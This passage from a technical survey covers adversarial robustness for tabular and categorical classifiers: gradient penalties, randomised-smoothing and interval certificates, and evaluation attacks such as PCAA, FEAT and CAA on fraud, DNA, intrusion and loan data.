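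Random rounding worked best, probably because it produced more varied examples. Training with it covered about four times as many distinct malicious vectors as ordinary training, compared with 2.6 times for fixed rounding and no increase for single-bit ascent. Random rounding also raised the share of harmless programs flagged as malware from 8.2% to 11.8%, although overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. The best model still missed 35% of the malware under the attack that was most effective against it.

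Training can also skip the relaxation and search valid records directly, if the search is fast enough. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, did this for card fraud with boosted trees. They attack a sample of the fraudulent transactions, update the trees on the altered records, and repeat until performance under attack stabilises on separate data. One of their search methods, stochastic coordinate descent, goes through the features one at a time, changing each in turn. When an attack switches the card, it replaces all of the card's attributes with those of another card from the data, which avoids combinations that no real card has.

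The main difficulty in their setting is derived features, such as the number of transactions with a card in the last 24 hours, which changes with the card or the time of a purchase. Recalculating these features exactly after every change would be slow, so Melo and colleagues estimate many of them with look-up tables and regression models. In their training records, the features that the fraudster controls have valid values, but some of the others are approximate. They report that adversarial training prevents a performance loss of about 30% under moderate attacks, but lowers performance without an attack by 4% to 7%. Under their most aggressive attacks, the undefended model does no better than random guessing.

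## Gradient penalties, random noise and certificates for categorical inputs

Some defences need no attack during training. One penalises the model for high sensitivity to its inputs. Another averages the model's predictions over many random changes to a record. This averaging can also yield a certificate, which is a proof that the prediction for a given record stays the same for every input in a stated set.

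### Penalising the input gradient

The input gradient measures how fast the loss changes when each entry of the input changes slightly. Drucker and Le Cun penalised it as early as 1992, under the name "double backpropagation". *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) revived the idea as a defence, with the cross-entropy as the loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \sum_n \Big( L(\theta,x_n,y_n)+\lambda\,\lVert\nabla_x L(\theta,x_n,y_n)\rVert_2^2\Big).$$

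The parameter $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the input gradient takes one backward pass through the network, and working out how to shrink it takes another. Together, the two passes take much less computation than 20 attack steps per record.

On one-hot data, switching from value $a$ to value $b$ lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1. If $g$ is the gradient, the estimated change in the loss is $g_b-g_a$, which HotFlip also uses to choose substitutions. If the gradient is 3 for all four card brands, the estimated effect of every switch is zero, but the penalty, which sums the squared entries, is 4 × 9 = 36. Subtracting the average gradient over each feature's entries before squaring would remove this unnecessary part of the penalty.

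A more serious problem is that the gradient only measures how the loss changes near the one-hot corner, while the attacker moves all the way to another corner. Let $t$ be the share of the card's mass that has moved from Mastercard to Visa. Suppose the margin stays at 2 until $t=0.5$ and then falls with a slope of −6. The gradient at the Mastercard corner is zero, so the penalty is also zero, but a full switch lowers the margin to −1 and the model misclassifies the record. The gradient can also overstate the effect of a switch. If the margin starts at 2 and falls with a slope of −10 but levels off at $t=0.1$, the gradient predicts a margin of −8 after a full switch, while the actual margin is 1.

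With the cross-entropy loss, this can go wrong even for a linear model. If the margin is $10-15t$, the model is so confident at $t=0$ that the loss has a slope of only 0.0007, but a full switch to $t=1$ raises the loss from almost zero to 5. Penalising the gradient of the margin would avoid this particular error, because the margin has the same slope everywhere.

*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) proves that a small loss gradient guarantees robustness if the modulus of continuity, which limits how much a function can vary over a given distance, is also small. This second condition is hard to meet for one-hot inputs because substituting one category for another moves the input a distance of $\sqrt2$. If the gradient changes by at most $C$ per unit of distance, the loss can rise by up to $\lVert g\rVert_2\, r+Cr^2/2$ over a distance $r$. The second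 term is $C$ for one substitution, 200 times the $0.005\,C$ for an image change with an l2 length of 0.1.

A gradient penalty can also make gradient-based attacks fail without making the model robust, a problem known as gradient obfuscation. The 2019 paper found no sign of this in its experiments and reports that the penalty was competitive with adversarial training. Obfuscation is still worth checking for on one-hot data, because Cat-PGD hardly moves where the gradient is tiny. It would barely leave a corner that the penalty has flattened, even if actually switching the category would fool the model.

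### Integrated gradients and IGSG

Integrated gradients replace the gradient at one point with an average along the straight path between two inputs, $x$ and $x'$. For entry $j$,

$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x'_j-x_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_j}\big(x+\alpha(x'-x)\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The sum of these values over all entries equals the exact change in the loss, $L(x')-L(x)$. The same formula works for the margin. In the first example above, the slope is 0 on half of the path and −6 on the other half, so its average is −3, which matches the margin's fall from 2 to −1. In the second, the average slope is −1, which also matches the change in the margin.

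For a single known substitution, running the model on the new record gives the loss directly, without averaging gradients. Integrated gradients are more useful for dividing a joint effect between features. Suppose the loss rises by 1 if a fraudster changes both email domain and device, but does not rise if only one changes. For partial changes, suppose the loss rises by the product of the fractions of the two changes completed. The gradient at the original record is then zero for both features, but integrated gradients attribute 0.5 to each along the path on which both change together.

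The result depends on the baseline, which is the other end of the path. *Robusta* (2021), a method for selecting features, uses the average input. With one-hot data, this average would be a fractional record, such as a card that is 60% Visa and 30% Mastercard, so the path would run through mixtures that no customer can present.

*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) connects these ideas to adversarial training. If the penalty is the largest sum of integrated gradients of the loss over all allowed changes, adding it to the ordinary loss gives exactly the adversarial training objective. Using a different measure of the integrated gradients' size gives the gradient penalty as a special case. The first version still requires an attack during training to search for the worst change.

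In *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2024) developed a measure for categorical features, Integrated Gradient-Smoothed Gradient (IGSG). Their theoretical analysis finds that the risk from attacks depends mainly on how sensitive the model's attributions are for each feature and on the shape of its decision boundary. IGSG is meant to capture both. A smoothed gradient is generally the average of the gradients at many randomly altered copies of an input. In the example with the flat corner, fractional copies beyond the halfway point would show the slope of −6, which can't be seen from the gradient at the corner. Zhou and colleagues use IGSG to evaluate models without an attack and as a penalty during training.

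They report that the penalty beat the best existing robust training methods by about 0.4 to 12.2 percentage points of adversarial accuracy on average, with the clearest advantage on datasets with many dimensions. The significance of this result depends on how they adapted the continuous-input defences, since PGD training on a box is a weaker competitor than PGD training on the simplex with a cost limit. The paper's abstract does not specify the adaptation, so the range does not establish an advantage over Cat-PGD or PAdvT in particular. An "attack-free" method doesn't necessarily take less computation, because averaging over 20 points on a path needs 20 gradient computations, as many as Cat-PGD's 20 steps.

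### Checking every reachable record

None of these penalties proves anything about an individual record. In the fraud example, the defender can easily obtain a proof by going through the 480 combinations and computing the margin for each one within the attacker's budget. If all the margins are positive, no change within that budget can alter the prediction. This certificate is exact, works for trees as well as neural networks, and can use the dollar prices directly.

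With more features the check soon becomes impractical, as with the 18 billion DNA variants mentioned earlier. Bao, Han and colleagues describe certification for categorical inputs as NP-hard in *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data*, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Methods for larger problems therefore compute a bound instead, which may be too pessimistic.

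### Gaussian smoothing

Randomised smoothing obtains such a bound by replacing the model with a vote among noisy copies of the input. The standard version works as follows:

1. Add independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry, many times over.
2. Run the model on each noisy copy and count the predictions.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound $p$ on the probability of the winning class.
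4. If $p$ is above one half, the vote cannot change within an l2 distance of

$$r=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a normal distribution lies, about 2.33 for $p=0.99$. For several classes, *Position* (2025) gives a version that also uses an upper bound on the runner-up's probability, and with two classes this version gives the same radius. The method treats the model as a black box, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also emphasises, so it works for trees too. But the certificate applies to the vote, so the fraud system would have to use the vote for every transaction.

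Xu and colleagues list Gaussian smoothing among the defences that are hard to apply directly to categorical data. The proof still holds for one-hot vectors, though, because they are points in the same continuous space. Since $k$ substitutions move a record by $\sqrt{2k}$, a radius $r$ certifies $\lfloor r^2/2\rfloor$ of them. At $p=0.99$, noise of 0.5 gives a radius of 1.16 and certifies none, while noise of 1 gives 2.33 and certifies two:

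| Noise $\sigma$ | Certified at $p=0.95$ | Certified at $p=0.99$ | Certified at $p=0.999$ | Best guess of card correct | Best guess of email domain correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 82% | 39% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 55% | 12% |

The last two columns show how much information remains after adding noise, measured as the probability that the largest entry of the noisy vector is still the original one, for four card brands and 60 email domains. Choosing the largest entry is the best way to guess the original value if all values are equally common. With enough noise to certify two substitutions, the email domain is almost unrecognisable, so the model has to rely mainly on other features.

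The defender should therefore compare a smoothed model with the zeroed model described earlier, which is automatically certified against any change to email, device or card and needs no vote.

The certificate must also cover as many substitutions as the fraudster's budget allows. With 10 dollars, he can change at most two features, so a radius of 2 is enough, but with 25 dollars he can change all three, which requires a radius of 2.45. For the larger radius, at a noise level of 1, the probability $p$ must be at least 99.3%.

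The number of noisy copies also limits the certified radius. If all $N$ copies agree, the confidence bound is $p=\alpha^{1/N}$, where $\alpha$ is the accepted probability of a wrong certificate. With 200 copies and $\alpha=0.001$, $p$ is 0.966 and the radius is at most $1.83\,\sigma$. At $\sigma=1$, no model can be certified for more than one substitution with 200 copies. Certifying two substitutions requires at least 301 copies, all with the same prediction.

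### A certificate for network traffic

Li (2026) used these settings in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* to certify language models that detect attacks in network traffic. Li added noise only to the features an attacker controls directly, such as packet sizes and ports, and trained the models on copies of the records with the same noise. Certified accuracy is the share of test records that the vote classifies correctly with a radius of at least a stated size. For one of the models, LLaMA3-8B, on a 2018 traffic dataset, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05 was 20.6% without noise in training and 76% with it.

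Spreading the noise over all features reduced the 76% to 4%, but the model had not trained on noise in the uncontrollable features. When Li trained models on noise in all features, the advantage of restricting it to the controllable ones shrank to between 4 and 19 points. Most of the gap therefore came from a mismatch between the noise in training and the noise in the vote. Smoothing an ordinary one-hot classifier without retraining it would create the same mismatch.

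A real attacker can change a yes/no flag at will, which moves a 0/1 column by 1. Li's certificate offers no protection against this at its main radii, 0.05 to 0.15. Li calls the certificate conservative for flags because an attacker within these radii cannot flip one. Larger radii in the same experiments could cover such changes. With the highest noise, one model on one dataset reached a median radius of 1.83, enough to cover flips of three flags coded as 0 and 1.

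Unordered categories are harder to handle. Li numbers the 66 network services and scales the numbers to between 0 and 1, so neighbouring services are 0.015 apart. A radius of 0.15 covers switches to the nearest nine services on either side, but the numbering that determines these neighbours is arbitrary. Li left out two common datasets because one-hot encoding expands their features (in one case from 48 to 122 columns), while the attack budget is defined on the original features. The conversion into substitutions would solve this problem for the categorical features, but it would also require much larger radii.

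### Smoothing by random switches

Noise can also replace one category with another. Suppose each base in a DNA sequence stays as it is with probability 0.5 and is otherwise redrawn at random from the four bases. Each position then keeps its base 62.5% of the time and changes to each of the other three 12.5% of the time. Every noisy copy is a possible sequence, so the model never classifies a fractional input.

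Suppose the model misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. In the worst case, all these errors fall on copies that contain the attacker's new base. Switching to that base raises its probability at that position fivefold, from 12.5% to 62.5%, so the errors can grow to 5%. A second switch can raise them to 25%. A third raises them by less than a factor of five, because only about 0.2% of the original copies contain all three new bases. Those copies become 125 times as likely and the remaining errors at most 25 times as likely, for a total of at most 44.5%. This is still a minority, so the vote is certified against three switches.

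Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, describe this calculation as a fractional knapsack problem: the errors go first to the copies whose probability the attack multiplies most. They trace the tight certificates for discrete inputs to work by Lee and colleagues in 2019. The table compares the vote shares that the two kinds of noise require on DNA:

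| Substitutions | Gaussian noise, $\sigma=1$ | Random bases, half redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.1% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 99.4% |

Random bases require a smaller majority in every row and also preserve more information, since the best guess of the original base is right 62.5% of the time, compared with 55% under the Gaussian noise. The difference is larger for features with many values. If 90% of email domains are redrawn at random from the 60 possible ones, the original domain is about as hard to guess from a noisy copy as under Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. But certifying one change of domain takes only a 60% majority, compared with 92% for Gaussian noise. This suggests that Gaussian noise wastes much of its guarantee on fractional inputs, though it doesn't show which method certifies more records in practice, because a model may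 be more accurate under one type of noise than the other.

Another option is to replace values with a mask symbol. If each feature is masked with probability $\beta$, an attack on $k$ features has no effect on the copies that mask all of them, a share of $\beta^k$. In the worst case, the attack makes the model wrong on all other copies, so certification requires $p>1.5-\beta^k$, where $p$ is the share of copies the model classifies correctly before the attack. With $\beta=0.9$, the threshold is 60% for one substitution and 97% for six. Seven substitutions cannot be certified even if the model is right on every copy.

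Delattre and colleagues observed the trade-off between information and protection in a safety filter for images with text, where an attacker appends words to the prompt. They randomly redrew each appended word piece with probability $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 increased the average number of certified additions from 2.29 to 8.00 but reduced the share of certified examples from 82% to 41%. At $\beta=1$, random text replaces everything the attacker appends, so none of the attacker's text reaches the filter.

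Delattre and colleagues' main contribution is a certificate for records that mix categories and numbers. Separate certificates for the two parts don't guarantee that the prediction withstands changes to both at once. Suppose 95% of the vote is correct, with the DNA noise above on a four-valued category and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 on the numeric features. The prediction withstands one switch of the category if the numbers stay fixed, or a numeric change of 1.64 if the category stays fixed. But the switch can lower the correct vote to 75%, which withstands a numeric change of only 0.67. Applying one bound after the other is valid but may be too pessimistic. Delattre and colleagues instead calculate the joint worst case exactly for this kind of noise, given only the original vote.

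They tested the certificate on Adult, a census dataset, with a linear classifier and one-hot categories. Without category substitutions, over 30% of records had a correct prediction certified for numeric changes up to 1.9, but with two substitutions, no record had one beyond 0.75. They describe this as a sanity check, and it is a limited one because the worst case for a linear classifier can be computed exactly without random votes. The votes are also slow on large models. Their text-and-image filter took about 500 seconds per input to process 10,000 noisy copies on an H100 graphics card.

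### Interval bounds

Interval bounds certify the original network without any random votes. They begin with a range for each input number and calculate the range that each layer can produce, until they reach the margin. Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both applied this approach to word substitutions in 2019. For a layer that computes $Wx+b$ from inputs between $l$ and $u$, the lowest possible output is

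$$W^{+}l+W^{-}u+b,$$

where $W^{+}$ keeps the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones. Training can minimise the loss at the worst margin that these ranges allow, again without an attack.

The ranges usually allow combinations of coordinates that no real value has. With the example matrix $Q$ from the introduction, the first coordinate of a card's embedding lies between −0.5 and 1.0 and the second between −0.4 and 0.9. Suppose the margin is 0.6 plus the sum of the two coordinates. Its lowest value for a real card is 0.2, for American Express, so no change of card can fool the model. But the lower bound computed from the ranges combines −0.5 from American Express with −0.4 from Mastercard, which gives a margin of −0.3, so certification fails.

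This particular loss is avoidable because the margin is linear in the one-hot vector. One can compute the margin for each card and take the minimum, which is also the exact minimum over the simplex. The same method gives exact ranges for each unit in a network's first layer. The interval calculation for later layers still allows all the units to take their worst values at once. For example, if two units always have the same value, between −0.5 and 1.0, their difference is always zero, but the intervals allow anything from −1.5 to 1.5.

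A positive lower bound on the margin over a relaxed set also holds for real attacks, because the set contains every record the attacker can reach. A negative bound does not show that an attack exists, and even the exact minimum over the simplex can fail to certify a safe record. In the earlier example, where the loss is low for Visa and Mastercard but high halfway between them, the margin is at least 0.71 for either card and −1.25 at the midpoint. Checking the two cards directly certifies the record, but a valid lower bound over the whole line between them cannot, because it can be no higher than −1.25.

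## Testing the trained model with attacks that use only valid records

Certificates rarely cover every record at the budget a defender cares about, so most researchers test a defence by attacking it. If an attack outputs only valid records within the budget, a real attacker could achieve each of its successes. A failure is weaker evidence, because a different attack might succeed.

### Trying every combination

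Exhaustive search is the one attack that misses nothing. If a record has $n$ features with $d$ possible values each, the number of records that differ from it in exactly $k$ features is

$$\binom{n}{k}(d-1)^k.$$

This number varies widely between two datasets that Xu and colleagues attacked. Splice contains DNA fragments with 60 positions and five possible values per position. IPS contains records from an intrusion-prevention system, with 20 features and 1,103 possible values per feature.

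| Substitutions | Splice | IPS |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 240 | 22,040 |
| Exactly 2 | 28,320 | about 231 million |
| Exactly 3 | about 2.2 million | about 1.5 trillion |

Suppose the model can classify 10,000 records per second. Testing all single and double substitutions for the 3,190 records in Splice then takes about two and a half hours, which is acceptable for a final test. For IPS, testing every combination of two substitutions takes more than six hours for a single record, and testing every combination of three takes almost five years. Testing every single substitution takes only about two seconds per IPS record, so a full check at a budget of one is nearly always possible.

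### Preselecting features

Most faster attacks first choose a few promising features and then search only those. Xu and colleagues compare four versions, which differ in how they choose the features and set their values.

Ranking by loss means trying every alternative value of every feature, one at a time, and keeping the features that change the loss most. Ranking by gradient replaces these trials with one gradient computation at the original record. The attack can then try all combinations of values for the chosen features, or it can work greedily, finding the best value for the first feature and fixing it before going on to the next. The table gives the approximate number of records the model must classify for a budget of three.

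| Choice of features | Choice of values | Splice | IPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| By loss | All combinations | 365 | 1.3 billion |
| By loss | Greedy | 252 | 25,346 |
| By gradient | All combinations | 125 | 1.3 billion |
| By gradient | Greedy | 12 | 3,306 |

Greedy search with gradient ranking tries only 12 of the more than two million possible altered records on Splice, so it is unlikely to find most of the adversarial examples.

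PCAA, the sampling attack used in PAdvT, avoids preselection by optimising the probabilities for all features at once. The success rates on AG's News, where each character is a feature with 70 possible values, were as follows:

| Attack | 1 substitution | 3 substitutions | 5 substitutions | Time at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By loss, all combinations | 41.2% | 75.9% | over 10 hours | 356 s |
| By loss, greedy | 41.2% | 66.3% | 86.6% | 15.5 s |
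| By gradient, all combinations | 32.4% | 67.8% | over 10 hours | 151 s |
| By gradient, greedy | 32.4% | 56.1% | 72.3% | 0.5 s |
| PCAA | 46.3% | 76.7% | 90.2% | 19.2 s |

When attacks can make three substitutions, 43.9% of the articles survive the fastest attack and 23.3% survive PCAA. Testing the same model with the fastest attack instead of PCAA therefore makes it look 20.6 percentage points more robust.

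The column for one substitution shows how often the gradient selects the wrong feature. At this budget, all the attacks try every value of the feature they choose, so they differ only in which feature they choose. Ranking features by gradient instead of loss lowers the success rate by 8.8 points on AG's News, 10.4 on Splice and 24.6 on IPS. The gradient at the original record poorly predicts the effect of a full substitution, which is also a problem for gradient penalties.

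PCAA's advantage depends on the dataset. Its running time hardly changes with the budget, so it is useful for IPS, where trying all combinations took over ten hours at budgets of three or more substitutions. On Splice, however, with a budget of three, ranking by loss and trying all combinations succeeded on 86.6% of the records in 1.4 seconds, while PCAA took 3.2 seconds and succeeded on 86.1%.

### A brute-force attack that misses successes

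In the table, PCAA succeeds more often at one substitution than the attack that is meant to try all combinations. The success rates are 46.3% and 41.2% on the articles, and 67.6% and 66.1% on IPS. This should be impossible if the combinations attack were really exhaustive, because it would also try every record that PCAA produces.

Preselection can explain this. At a budget of one, the first stage queries every single-feature substitution, but uses the results only to rank the features. The attack then searches only the feature with the largest change in loss. As in the introduction's three-class example, the substitution with the highest loss may leave the prediction correct while one with a lower loss changes it. If the two affect different features, the attack discards the successful substitution. The same can happen if the code ranks features by the absolute change in loss, because a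 substitution that greatly lowers the loss could then determine which feature the attack searches.

Xu and colleagues do not discuss the discrepancy, so this is only a possible cause. Splice also has three classes, and the two attacks gave the same result there at one substitution (72.1% each). The remedy is to check the prediction as well as the loss each time the model classifies a record, which needs no extra queries. The "exhaustive search" in the PAdvT results reported earlier is this same attack, so those error rates are also lower limits.

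### When greedy search has a guarantee

Forward stepwise greedy search chooses features as it goes instead of fixing the list in advance. In each round, it tries every remaining feature and adds the one that helps most. It also tries each candidate together with every subset of the earlier changes, so it can undo a change that no longer helps. The number of subsets doubles each round, so the number of queries grows quickly. For IPS, three rounds take about 143,000 queries and five rounds about 575,000.

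Wang, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Attackability Characterization of Adversarial Evasion Attack on Discrete Data*, worked out how close this search comes to the best attack. Let $g(S)$ be the highest score for the attacker's desired class that changes to the features in $S$ can achieve, with a score near zero before the attack. The answer depends on the submodularity ratio,

$$\gamma=\min_{S,A}\frac{\sum_{a\in A}\big[g(S\cup\{a\})-g(S)\big]}{g(S\cup A)-g(S)}.$$

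The numerator adds up what the changes in $A$ achieve one at a time, and the denominator is what they achieve together. If features mostly help the attacker independently, or partly duplicate each other, the ratio is at least 1. If they work mainly in combination, it is close to zero. The guarantee is

$$g(\text{greedy})\ \ge\ (1-e^{-\gamma})\,g(\text{best}),$$

which is 63% of the best score for $\gamma=1$.

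Suppose a fraudster may change two features. A new device raises the probability of "benign" by 0.2. A new email domain or a new card alone raises it by 0.1, but the two together raise it by 0.8. Greedy search picks the device first, adds one of the others and ends at about 0.3, so the transaction still counts as fraud. The best attack changes the email domain and card and reaches 0.8. The ratio for these two features is (0.1 + 0.1)/0.8 = 0.25, and at that ratio the theorem guarantees greedy search only 22% of the best score.

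To bound the ratio for a particular classifier, Wang, Han and colleagues require that its score $f$ stay close to the linear prediction from its gradient. The main part of the condition limits the error of that prediction by a constant $M$:

$$\big|f(x')-f(x)-\nabla f(x)\cdot(x'-x)\big|\ \le\ \tfrac{M}{2}\lVert x'-x\rVert_2^2.$$

The guaranteed ratio is higher for smoother functions (smaller $M$) and for functions closer to concave. Earlier work obtained guarantees by forbidding negative parameters in the network, which rules out most models in use. The newer condition excludes almost no models, because two different one-hot records are at least √2 apart, so some value of $M$ always works on a finite set of records if the gradients are finite. The size of $M$ still matters, because $k$ substitutions have a squared distance of $2k$, which lets the score deviate from the linear prediction by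 up to $kM$. At $M=0.5$, two substitutions allow an error of 1, the whole range of a probability.

For non-concave functions, the guaranteed ratio also falls towards zero as the gradient at the original record shrinks. The guarantee is therefore weakest for records that the model classifies very confidently, where a defender most wants to know whether the confidence is justified.

Even a ratio of 1 does not guarantee that greedy search finds a successful attack. *AdvCat* (Orsini, Bao and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar bound for the gap between the probabilities of the correct class and the closest wrong class. If the best attack just closes this gap, forward stepwise greedy search might still leave a gap of 0.37. Stochastic greedy search, which saves time by trying only a random selection of features in each round, might leave a gap of 0.75.

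### Bandit search

*AdvCat* also contains an attack based on multi-armed bandits. The name comes from slot machines: a gambler has to divide a limited number of plays between machines whose average payouts are unknown. Here, each feature is a machine, and its payout is how much a change to it helps the attack. In every round, the search picks the feature with the highest value of

$$\bar\mu_i+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\log t}{2T_i}},$$

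where $\bar\mu_i$ is the average payout of feature $i$ so far, $T_i$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $t$ is the current round, and $\alpha$ controls how much the search explores. With $\alpha=2$ in round 20, a feature with ten trials and an average of 0.6 gets 1.15, whereas one with two trials and an average of 0.4 gets 1.62. The search tries the second feature next, because two trials say little about its real payout.

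This search tries every value of every feature once, then needs only one query per round. It uses only the model's class probabilities, not gradients, so it works for decision trees. The same is true of the greedy searches in *AdvCat*.

Bao, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-dimensional Categorical Inputs*, combined the bandit with gradients in an attack called FEAT:

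1. Allow the one-hot entries to be fractional, compute the gradient of the model's output at the current record, and keep the $L$ features with the largest gradients.
2. Change each of these features once and record the payout, which is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, plus 1 to keep it from being negative.
3. Run several rounds of bandit search on these features. The score that picks the next feature also takes into account how much each feature's payouts vary.
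4. Recompute the gradient at the altered record and start again, until the attack reaches its budget or its time limit.

Steps 1 and 4 amount to orthogonal matching pursuit, a technique that repeatedly selects the features with the most influence on the remaining objective. Recomputing the ranking improves on the gradient attacks in the table above, which compute it only once. FEAT uses the fractional values only to rank features, and every record it tries is one-hot. Bao and colleagues set the number of bandit rounds between gradient computations to a third of the budget. They report that FEAT needs between a tenth and a third as much computation as earlier attacks and changes fewer features.

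FEAT also has a theoretical guarantee, but it is weaker than it appears. Standard bandit theory assumes that a machine's average payout stays constant, whereas the effect of changing one feature depends on which others have already changed. Bao and colleagues restart the bandit regularly because they observed that the payouts of the top-ranked features are roughly stable over a few rounds, but they acknowledge that they have no proof. The bound in *AdvCat* also compares the search only with always choosing the single best feature, so it does not directly show how close the search gets to the best combination. In the fraud example, the device is the best single feature but is not part of the best pair.

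### Searching by cost

Unlike these attacks, a graph search takes into account the price of each substitution, which is why Kireev and colleagues used one to test Cat-PGD. Each valid record is a point in the graph, each substitution connects two points, and the length of the connection is the price of the substitution.

The simplest version checks modified records in order of total cost. For the fraud data, it would try a new device type for 10 cents, a yahoo.com address for 12 cents, both for 22 cents, and then the paid email domains, which start at 10 dollars. The first misclassified record it finds is the cheapest successful attack. Running this search once for each test record gives adversarial accuracy at every budget. For example, suppose evasion costs at most 22 cents for 30% of the transactions that the model initially classifies correctly. If no other free change or paid domain helps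 the attacker, the model still classifies the other 70% correctly at a budget of 1 dollar or 15 dollars.

With many features, the search has to visit too many records before it reaches the expensive ones. Guided versions visit the most promising records first, for example those with the largest rise in the model's score per dollar. They are faster, but the first successful attack they find may not be the cheapest, and a search that stops after a fixed number of steps can miss successful attacks.

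*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compares its own attack, CAA, with a guided graph search called BF*, which was limited to 100 steps per search and sorted numeric features into 150 bins. On WiDS, a set of intensive-care records used to predict survival, BF* ran for 10,472 seconds and left TabNet with an accuracy of 73.1%. CAA took 25 seconds and reduced it to 5.3%. A long running time is therefore no evidence of a thorough search, although this comparison does not show that the graph search failed in Kireev and colleagues' tests, which had far fewer attackable features and different settings.

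### Combining gradients and search under rules

CAA is designed for data in which rules link the features. It runs two attacks in succession. The first, CAPGD, is a version of projected gradient descent that subtracts a penalty for broken rules from the loss. In the Lending Club data, for example, a loan must run for 36 or 60 months, and a customer's open accounts cannot outnumber the total accounts. The penalty for these two rules is

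$$\min\big(|\text{term}-36|,\,|\text{term}-60|\big)+\max\big(0,\ \text{open}-\text{total}\big).$$

A record with a 40-month loan and 12 open accounts out of a total of 10 has a penalty of 6, which is 4 for the loan term plus 2 for the accounts. CAPGD runs once from the original record and once from a random point nearby. It halves its step size when the loss stops improving, and it recalculates features that must equal a formula, such as a monthly average.

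The second attack, MOEVA, is a genetic search that uses no gradients. It keeps a population of altered records, combines and mutates them, and selects those that do best on three goals: a low probability for the correct class, a small distance from the original, and few broken rules. CAA runs MOEVA only on the records for which CAPGD found no successful attack, so CAA is up to five times faster than MOEVA alone. At the end, CAA checks whether each output is misclassified, is close enough to the original and follows the rules.

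Simonetto and colleagues tested CAA on five types of neural network and four datasets, using both ordinary training and adversarial training on PGD examples. The table shows some of the more informative results. All figures are accuracies on the attacked class (phishing addresses, loans that were not repaid, botnet traffic, patients who died).

| Dataset, network | Ordinary, clean | CAPGD | MOEVA | CAA | Adversarial training, clean | CAA |
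|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, STG | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.2% | 58.0% | 94.3% | 90.0% |
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% | 73.9% | 70.3% |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| Botnet, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Botnet, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% | 95.1% | 94.0% |
| WiDS, TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% | 98.4% | 58.4% |

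On the botnet data, which has 360 rules, the gradient attack (CAPGD) broke no records for any of the five networks. The genetic search (MOEVA) broke every record for TabNet, which would have looked perfectly robust if tested only with CAPGD. On WiDS, CAPGD was stronger than MOEVA. Across all datasets and networks, 953 records were broken only by MOEVA, 477 only by CAPGD, and five only by BF*.

Adversarial training worked well for TabTransformer on the loan data, where accuracy under CAA rose from 7.9% to 70.3% with no loss on unaltered records. STG had stopped recognising bad loans in the same data, so the gap of only 3.5 points between its clean and attacked accuracy is not evidence of robustness. TabNet's clean accuracy of 98.4% on WiDS is suspicious because a model that predicted death for almost every patient would also score close to 100% on the patients who died, and no attack could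 easily change its predictions. Accuracy on the attacked class should therefore be reported together with accuracy on the other class.

These results may also be weak evidence about substitutions, because the default l2 limit of 0.5 may rule them out. The attacks may have succeeded only by changing numeric features. At a limit of 5, which does allow substitutions, the ordinary STG network's accuracy on WiDS dropped from 63.8% to 7.8%.

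More attack effort usually lowers the scores further. MOEVA ran for 100 generations by default, and in that test the ordinary RLN network scored 94.0% on the botnet data. With 200 generations, the ordinary RLN and VIME networks both fell below 40%, and with 1,000 both fell to zero. VIME's 94.0% after adversarial training also comes from the default test, so a longer search would be worthwhile there.

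Accuracy sometimes rose when the attack was given a larger distance limit or more time. On the loan data, STG's accuracy under CAA was 38.5% at a distance limit of 1 and 48.9% at a limit of 5. A larger limit only adds records to the attack set, so accuracy against a perfect attacker cannot rise. The attack must have missed examples at the larger limit that it had found at the smaller one. TabTransformer's accuracy on the same data also rose when MOEVA ran for more generations. Simonetto and colleagues found that the genetic search was discarding successful records in favour of others that did better on distance or rules. A population ten times as large fixed this but took 3.4 times as long. Saving every successful record as soon as it appears would fix it in less time.

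### Tabular foundation models

TabPFNv2 and TabICL are recent transformers for tabular data that need no training on the task. Their developers trained them in advance on synthetic tables, and they classify a new record by inferring the pattern from labelled records supplied as context. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, attacked both with CAA at a distance limit of 0.5. On the loan data, accuracy on the attacked class fell from 59.7% to 9.0% for TabPFNv2 and from 59.6% to 10.2% for TabICL. XGBoost, a common tree-based model, fell to 10.3%, while STG kept 52.6%.

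Djilani and colleagues also tried to make the foundation models more robust. Their method, adversarial in-context learning, leaves the model's weights alone and replaces records in the context with attacked versions that keep the correct label. They generated these either with the gradient attack CAPGD or with the full CAA. The results for TabPFNv2 on the phishing data show why the choice of test matters:

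| Context | Clean | Under CAPGD | Under CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 47.6% | 25.2% |
| Attacked with CAPGD | 95.6% | 94.7% | 25.9% |
| Attacked with CAA | 96.2% | 96.1% | 69.4% |

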